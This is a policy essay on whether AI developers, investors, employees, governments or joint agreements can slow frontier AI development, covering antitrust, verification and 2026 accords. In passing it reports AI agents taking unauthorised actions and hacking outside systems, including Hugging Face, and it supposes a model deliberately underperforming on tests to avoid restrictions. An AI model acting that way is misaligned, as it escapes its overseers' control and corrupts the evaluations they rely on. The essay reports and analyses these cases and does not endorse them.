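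In July, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the software, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. But K3 did complete a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

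Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach this level. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on one new simulated network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, this difference doesn't show that either model is better. The networks also had no human defenders, so neither result shows that the models could break into a well-protected company.

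| Model held back | Comparable model from another developer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (February 2019) | Copy from Brown University, August 2019 | About 6 months |
| First Claude (summer 2022) | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 3 to 5 months |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-5.5, April, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, June | 3 to 11 weeks |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October, with weights in November | 6 to 7 months |

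The catch-up times support the premise that others soon follow, but they reflect how far ahead each developer was more than the effect of its restraint. OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos. To find the effect of withholding Mythos, we would need to know how soon Moonshot would have matched it if Anthropic had sold access to anyone in April.

The sample is also small, and none of the cases tests a long halt in development, because each developer delayed a release but continued its research. The sample is probably biased too, since the public hears about restraint mainly when it fails or when a company talks about it. If a developer quietly dropped a dangerous line of research and nobody else took it up, the case would not appear in any such table.

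### What rivals did while OpenAI paused

OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August 2026. Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today* (2026) reports that almost every laboratory released something over roughly the same fortnight. Alibaba published the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.4 trillion parameters. Meta released three versions of its Muse model, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash set a speed record. On 30 August, DeepSeek released an experimental model that handles both images and text, Build Fast with AI reported. OpenAI also kept competing by cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

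Anthropic behaved less like the rival in the argument. It said that its most capable models did not need a pause, but about two weeks later it revealed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic also moved around 150 engineers to security work. Its pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's, but the companies had no agreement, and Anthropic's own incidents explain the pause better than OpenAI's example does.

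The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), compares the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He admits that AI companies had no such rule. He also mentions less noble explanations for a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to cut spending before selling shares.

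During OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, Google gave its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to selected partners, and it released the model to the public on 13 October. Argon brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February, but it scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, three points below OpenAI's Astra.

Other companies continued, as the argument predicts, but OpenAI was still level with the leader three weeks after its second pause. This is weak evidence about longer pauses. A model released during a two-week pause is the product of months of earlier work, so its release doesn't show whether the developer sped up in response. A six-month halt would have given rivals more time and more reason to take advantage of it.

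### What holding back costs

Amodei has called the decision not to release Claude in 2022 "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). Anthropic lost the chance to lead the chatbot market. But the company recovered, and four years later investors valued it at about $1.3 trillion.

Developers lost less by withholding models in the other cases. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion the month after it withheld Mythos Preview. It also gained influence, as banks and governments around the world were asking it for access. But the attention hurt Anthropic too, because officials who believed its warnings later ordered it to restrict its models.

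There is little evidence that restraint drives staff away, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it was going too fast. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both survived. A smaller developer that held back and then ran out of money would be much stronger evidence for the premise, but few people would remember it. All the delays were also short, and costs that a company can bear for a few months might ruin it over two years.

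### What followers learn from the leader

The calculation with the four-month lead assumed that a follower's speed does not depend on the leader. But if followers learn from the leader's products, withholding those products could slow the followers down.

Suppose a Chinese developer is seven months behind and would progress at half speed if it could not train on answers from new American models. It would reach today's frontier in seven months if American developers released their models as usual, and in 14 months if they withheld them. In this case, the leader's restraint would slow the spread of the capability even though every follower kept trying.

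The Kimi K3 results give some support for this. K3 was far behind American models at building cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this gap with American accusations that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. American companies train and filter their public models to refuse this kind of work, so a developer that copied their answers would have few examples to learn from. But K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 about three months later, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to approved users. Unless Moonshot had secret access, it probably acquired much of this skill by some means other than distillation. The half-speed assumption may therefore be too generous, at least for hacking.

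A leading developer can also help its competitors without releasing a model. If it publishes its method, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, competitors can learn what to do, and if it only announces a result, they still learn that the result is possible. Complete secrecy would slow them more, but the public would then not get warnings like the one about Mythos.

### Using a lead for safety

A leading developer can make good use of its lead even if its rivals do not slow down. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public two months after it announced Mythos Preview, and used the time to develop filters while its partners looked for flaws. Among 21 large software developers and other organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that part of the rise may have come from extra spending on the search rather than a better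 model.

Software patches can also help attackers if users are slow to install them. Epoch AI's researchers gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 access to Firefox patches that had not yet reached users. The model used them to work out how to attack six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Anthropic can influence who has a capability only until developers who publish weights catch up. In July, AISI estimated the lead over those developers at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025, and in December it found that the lead had broadly held. A month of delay by Anthropic therefore uses up a large part of that lead.

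### Whether others follow an example

Restraint could also slow the field by persuading others to do the same. GPT-2 provides a small example. In June 2019, before the Brown group published its copy, a student named Connor Leahy described his own attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had planned to publish the model but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, partly because he did not want to make it harder for companies to hold models back. His model later proved weaker than the original, so his decision delayed little. The Brown group also knew of OpenAI's concerns but published anyway.

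By 2026 staged release had become common. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI released its less restricted cyber model to verified users only, and Google gave Argon to partners first. But OpenAI and Google faced similar dangers and pressure from the White House, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example influenced them. The companies adopted a form of restraint that delays them by only a few weeks and lets them sell to large customers in the meantime, and nobody copied Anthropic's more expensive decision of 2022.

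One party's restraint may also influence only some of the developers who matter. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro after a year in which American companies had restricted models of similar ability. K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks in AISI's tests.

### Chips and control over the leading companies

The US government is the main exception to the premise that no one party controls the others, because the leading companies are all American. In June 2026 officials kept the best new models from OpenAI and Anthropic off the general market for 13 to 19 days. Axios pointed out at the time that a rule for all American developers would still leave them under pressure from China.

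The United States also has some control over foreign developers because it restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. New computing power worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. If China's supply grew at that rate, it would reach America's present level in a little over two years.

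Chinese models are only about four to eight months behind American ones, despite a large shortage of chips. Chinese developers can make up for some of the shortage by concentrating their chips on a few projects, finding more efficient methods and learning from American models. Tighter export controls would also take time to have an effect, because China would keep the chips it already has. The United States needs other countries' help to enforce the controls, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

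Chip controls are better at limiting the training of new models than the use of existing ones. In AISI's tests, each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42 to run. Once such a model can be downloaded, a criminal group needs very little computing power to use it.

### How much each party could slow

The table gives rough estimates for each party acting alone, based on the leads and cases above. The estimates assume that the other parties do not change their behaviour in response.

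| Party | Delay to the frontier | Delay to the spread of a capability |
|---|---|---|
| One company | None if it is behind or level, perhaps four months with a lead like that of Mythos | Weeks before an American rival offers something similar, about half a year before open weights do |
| One investor | Almost none | Almost none |
| Employees of one company | As long as they can stop its work, up to the length of its lead | The same as for their company |
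| Users who boycott one company | Almost none | None, if they move to a rival |
| One regulator, such as the European Commission | Little | As long as its order lasts, but only in its own territory |
| The US government | About four to eight months | About the same, or more if followers depend on American models |
| The Chinese government | None while its companies are behind | Possibly months, if it stops them publishing weights |

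An ordinary investor's money is easy to replace. If one fund had stayed out of Anthropic's record share sale in November, it would hardly have affected the company. Microsoft and Amazon have more influence because they supply computing power as well as money, and either could disrupt a developer for months by withdrawing that computing power. But both have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so doing this would damage their own holdings. Siegler notes that their chief executives are content to let others lead at the frontier, but this does not mean they want the leaders to slow down.

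A few hundred employees could bring a company to a halt if they included the people who run its largest training projects. But a strike for slower development would divide the staff, unlike the 2023 campaign to bring back OpenAI's chief executive. A strike would also stop only one company, unless staff elsewhere joined in. Employees may have less power in the future, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

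A boycott of one company may not slow the field, because someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription in protest can switch to Anthropic or Google, which gives a rival more money for its next model. Even users who give up AI altogether may have no effect for a while. When OpenAI was turning away new subscribers to its $200 plan after launching Astra, for example, other customers would have replaced those who left. Users have had more success in getting a withdrawn model restored, as they did with GPT-4o.

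A regulator can bind every company that sells in its territory, so none of them loses customers there to a less careful rival. The European Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market for years, but the developer could sell it elsewhere and continue its research in the United States. A European order would slow development only if the lost sales were large enough to change the company's plans.

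The US government could do much more to slow the field. If it stopped all frontier development at home, the most advanced models would not improve until Chinese developers caught up. Progress would then depend on those developers and would probably be slower, because they have fewer chips. The government could block the release of a finished model for longer than it could keep the same capabilities from becoming available elsewhere. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models sometime in 2027.

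China has less influence over the frontier, but perhaps more over who can use the capabilities that frontier models had six months earlier. Chinese companies made GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which were successively the most capable open-weight models at hacking in AISI's 2026 tests. If Beijing told these companies to keep such models on their own servers, criminals elsewhere would have to wait for another developer to release an equally capable open-weight model.

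### Why a party might hold back anyway

Even if a company could not slow the field, it would not follow that it should release its model. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a similar problem in 1973 with the example of George, a chemist who can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. His refusal would not reduce the number of weapons and might increase it, but Williams denied that this settles what George should do, because people are responsible for what they do themselves in a way that they are not responsible for what others do.

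A company also has a practical reason to hold back, because some harms come only from its own model. If OpenAI had kept its agents out of that July test until the controls were secure, the agents would not have broken into Hugging Face, regardless of what Anthropic or Moonshot did.

Rivals matter more when the danger is deliberate misuse. Suppose criminals would do 10 units of harm a month with a company's new model, and an equally useful one will be free to download in six months. If the company withholds its model for a year, it prevents 60 units of harm rather than 120, because the criminals switch to the other model halfway through. A six-month delay would prevent just as much. The company can decide whether preventing that harm is worth the sales it would lose and the help its customers would go without.

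## Agreements to slow down together and the obstacles to them

If every developer close to the frontier agreed to hold back dangerous models, the protection would last as long as the agreement did, and none of them would lose customers to the others. Since June 2026, company leaders, the White House and several governments have proposed or signed agreements on frontier AI, but none of the signed agreements requires anyone to slow down.

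### What a joint slowdown needs

The parties to a joint slowdown have to agree on its terms, check that everyone complies and punish those who don't. They also have to bring in every developer close to the frontier.

An agreement must state what has to slow down and by how much. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. If developers would otherwise reach those levels in two years, gaining one year would mean working at two-thirds of their normal speed for three years, and gaining two would mean working at half speed for four. Gaining one year through pauses alone would take 26 pauses as long as OpenAI's in August.

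The expected penalty has to outweigh what a company gains by cheating, so the fine must be larger when breaches are less likely to be caught. Suppose a breach brings a company three extra months at the frontier, worth $300 million. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine must exceed $600 million to deter it. If they catch one in ten, the fine must exceed $3 billion. In an assurance game, where each company prefers to slow down as long as the others do, good evidence of compliance may be enough without a fine.

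An agreement that leaves out some developers can gain only limited time. Suppose all the American developers work at half speed while Chinese developers, seven months behind, continue at the speed at which both groups worked before. The Chinese developers catch up after 14 months, during which the frontier advances by seven months of normal progress. Unless something else slows the Chinese developers too, working at half speed therefore gains seven months, the same as a complete halt would and less than Amodei wants.

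### The proposals of 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers pause together. Having one ready would save time in an emergency, but the parties would still have to decide when to pause and which work to stop. In their July letter, the employees also asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. In a statement supporting the letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said that acceleration "may be so high that the world will need to pace" AI, but gave no figure.

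Anthropic also proposed binding rules on release, which Amodei describes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. The plan would relieve some competitive pressure, because rivals would face the same wait. But a company whose models kept passing could develop new ones as fast as it liked.

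Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, which could write the terms of a slowdown and revise them faster than a legislature could. Whether companies had to follow those terms would depend on the authority behind the body. In many industries, standards are voluntary until a law, an insurer or a large customer requires them.

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access immediately, whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI promised to match this, according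 to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. But no company can put the limit on the rate of progress into effect alone, and the outline of the plan gives no figure for it.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as saying that OpenAI had already been talking with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. On 21 September OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States.

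President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
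- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The board committee addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But the auditors report to the company they audit. Unless the companies publish the results, rivals can't tell whether the others are keeping their word, so the accord does little to build the confidence that an assurance game requires.

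The accord also includes no penalties. It sets no limit on speed either, which is why Gan concluded that it would not slow the race. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign. The text leaves room for later laws. The signatories read it very differently from some of its supporters. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

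In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation with five elements. Risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators develop the earlier proposals. The other two are a requirement to pace the frontier and a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with ever less human help. A law could supply the penalties that the accord lacks. Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is in some tension with Anthropic's call in June for a way to pause together. But he added that the company would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

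Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

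| Proposal | Terms | Checks | Penalty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing plan, June | Safety tests before release; no limit on speed | Qualified outside testers | Government blocks or reverses release | Large models under US law |
| Amodei's essay, September | Common standards and a limit on speed, without a figure | Embedded evaluators | Left to governments | Democracies first, then others |
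| White House Accord, September | Four layers of control; no limit on speed | Auditors who report to the company's board | None | Five American developers and Nvidia |
| Amodei's principles, November | Safety rules and a speed limit | Audits and embedded evaluators | Whatever Congress enacts | Companies under US law |
| Paris Call, November | Testing and incident alerts; no common risk limit | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None | Ten companies and six countries |

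The agreements that companies have signed are the weakest in the table, as expected, since a proposal places little burden on its author until others accept it. Because the accord is so weak, it is a poor guide to how the companies would respond to an agreement with a real limit.

### Why an agreement among rivals is suspect

American antitrust law is based on the idea that customers gain when suppliers compete. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. If one AI company releases new models half as often, its customers can switch to a competitor. But when all the leading companies agree to the same slowdown, customers keep paying the same subscription price for older models and have no better alternative. An agreement to restrict output therefore hurts buyers in much the same way as an agreement to raise prices.

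US courts condemn the plainest agreements to limit competition, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. Safety does not easily count as one of those benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had chosen competition, and that anyone who thought competition was harmful should ask Congress for an exception. AI developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that competition was making them careless would be offering nearly the same defence.

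A safety standard is easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow down, because it describes what a product must do and leaves each company free to decide how much to make and when to sell it. A company that finds a quicker way to meet the standard can benefit from doing so. Companies can still abuse standards. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic ones, and the Supreme Court held in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied to them. A standard could also disguise a limit on output. If the leading companies agreed on a six-month test knowing that three weeks would be enough, the extra time would look like a joint delay.

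The table ranks what AI companies might do together by how risky it is likely to be under US law.

| Joint action | Main concern | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about an attack or a dangerous fault | Very little | Low |
| Adopt the same safety tests | The tests may shut out smaller rivals or cause needless delay | Moderate |
| Exchange launch dates or plans for training | Each company can delay without fear of being overtaken | High |
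| Agree on a maximum speed of development | Customers get better models later from everyone | Highest |

The actions most useful for a slowdown are at the bottom of the table. A company that knows its rivals are waiting has less reason to hurry, and antitrust lawyers see that weaker competition as a problem.

### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Read literally, such a waiver would protect talks about safety but not clearly protect a resulting agreement to develop models more slowly.

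The proposed exemptions differ in scope. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would exempt only the sharing of information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A broad exemption would do more for pacing than a narrow one, but it would be harder to grant and would give the companies more room to agree on matters unrelated to safety.

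Sam Altman disagreed with Amodei about the need to wait. He wrote that OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to do work that would give the companies confidence in one another's safety. Much of that work is in the upper half of the table, so both chief executives could be right about different activities.

Some lawyers agree with Altman. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, though they offer different degrees of protection. Under US law, companies can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it would challenge a plan. Joint research ventures that register with the authorities risk paying only for the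 damage they cause, instead of three times as much. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims, but the president has to want the agreement.

The US administration described the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their own position. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption. A US waiver would not settle the matter abroad. Constantin points out that Europe has no authority that companies can ask for one, since EU law normally leaves them to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies.

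In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers may not represent the profession. Guidance would help companies that fear government enforcement, but it would not stop a private lawsuit, and the companies were already facing one by then.

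Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September. They say the companies reduced the value of paid subscriptions by agreeing to slow down, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based on the companies' own public statements. Most of these date from 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis responded favourably to Amodei's essay within hours. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement, but not to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

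The case was still at an early stage in early December, with no reported ruling on whether the companies had agreed to anything. An agreement may be the hardest part to prove, because US courts usually require facts that point to one, and rivals can say the same thing in public without making a deal. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, although Google and Anthropic both released better models within two months of the alleged pact. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because defending against it is expensive and the plaintiffs' lawyers may obtain internal emails.

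The White House Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards, but it does not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices, because the companies had no exemption in law. AI developers would also need an exemption if they used their meetings to agree on how fast to proceed.

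### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Critics say a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Whether it would depends on which companies have to slow down. Suppose a challenger is a year behind the leaders and all of them normally work at the same speed. If only the leaders have to work at half speed, the challenger catches up in two years. If every company does, the challenger never catches up, and it needs two years instead of one to build what the leaders sell today.

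A limit that applies only at the frontier would therefore answer much of the objection, but not all of it, because a challenger that drew level would then have to obey the limit too and could not overtake. Such a limit also has a drawback for safety, because it could bring more companies to the frontier. That would mean more developers to monitor, and in several of the formal models it makes a race more dangerous.

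In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse but asks why the industry should police itself. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow and had reached two consecutive profitable quarters. Amodei gave critics some support by writing that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Preserving commercial advantage gives a company a good reason to join an agreement, but cartels offer their members a similar benefit.

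The critics mostly want to take the decision away from the companies. Karpf looks to regulation. The subscribers' lead lawyer objects to leaving AI safety to private agreements between for-profit companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer a structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership. When rivals have to meet, their lawyers usually want a fixed agenda, minutes and a lawyer in the room. Officials could go further by inviting smaller developers and customers, publishing the minutes and setting a date on which permission to meet expires.

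Amodei replies that Anthropic's testing plan exempts smaller models and includes safeguards against political favouritism. In his November essay, he also defends rules that could hurt Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the rules. A company that wanted only to shut out start-ups would gain little by keeping itself open to lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions but thinks Anthropic's own standard of safety is "woefully inadequate".

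Trump asked why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" if the government enforced it strongly. His administration's talk of moats implies instead that the companies would profit. Either could happen, since paperwork favours rich companies but a strict limit on the speed of development could ruin one with computing bills as large as Anthropic's.

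### How anyone could check compliance

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a large project is hard to hide. Developers and cloud companies could report their biggest training runs, and officials could compare the reports with chip sales and data centres' power use. Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but a fixed limit on it restricts developers less as methods improve. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, then after two years a developer that stays within the limit can build a model that would have needed eight times the limit at the start.

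Counting computing power also reveals little about how it is used. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run agents that design the next model in the afternoon. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore points out that auditors may need to identify the interactions in which AI is automating AI research. The group would prefer to cap each company's level of risk, as estimated by outside assessors, and gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year, and three such companies would run a combined risk of about 30% if their risks were independent. The group concedes that such a system needs more preparation than the alternatives and may be difficult to run competently. Risk is also much harder to measure than the speed of research, and METR's estimate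 of that speed at Anthropic was already very uncertain.

Embedded evaluators can see much more than a report shows, because they can read internal messages, watch training and talk to the engineers. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the public, while AI companies have so far chosen their own evaluators and decided what those evaluators may publish, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. Supervisors also need someone to act on what they find. In its review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve found that supervisors had noticed some of the bank's problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. And evaluators may never learn of a project that a company runs under another name or in another country.

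Companies could also disclose what their unreleased models can do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can race in secret, and disclosure would make that harder. But a test result depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer that wants a low score can use poor prompts or give the model too little time, and a capable model might perform badly on purpose if it could tell that a high score would bring restrictions. Rivals would also learn from a full disclosure how to catch up, and companies that exchanged the information directly might break antitrust law.

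An evaluator who works with several companies could collect the details needed to check compliance in confidence and announce only whether each company had stayed within the limit. The companies would learn enough to trust one another without being able to copy one another or plan their launches together. The public would have to trust the evaluator's findings, which is easier if the companies neither choose nor pay the evaluator.

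### Attempts between states

An agreement between governments could cover developers that an American law cannot reach. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The UN has the widest membership of any international organisation, but the secretary-general can't require states to accept a framework, and the permanent members of the Security Council, which include the United States and China, can veto any attempt to enforce one through the Council.

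A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. It plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could cover nearly every frontier developer, which neither the accord nor the Paris Call does. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Independent checks would be a useful start on verification, but the compact's announced subjects do not include a limit on the speed of AI development.

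Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. A drawback of that order is that other governments may find independent checks more credible if Britain already applies them to developers at home.

Verifying compliance is harder between states than between companies. Inspectors who could confirm that a data centre was not training a forbidden model might also see military work or learn enough to help someone steal the weights. The United States would be giving up part of its lead for a promise it could only partly verify. Amodei's third step accounts for this difficulty. So far the two powers have settled for a hotline to report incidents, which requires no inspectors.

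States can penalize one another through trade restrictions as well as fines. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with non-members. This made staying out expensive, and every UN member eventually joined. An AI agreement could work similarly if the United States and its allies sold advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection. China would have less to gain by joining if the current restrictions on selling it chips stayed in place either way, as Amodei wants.
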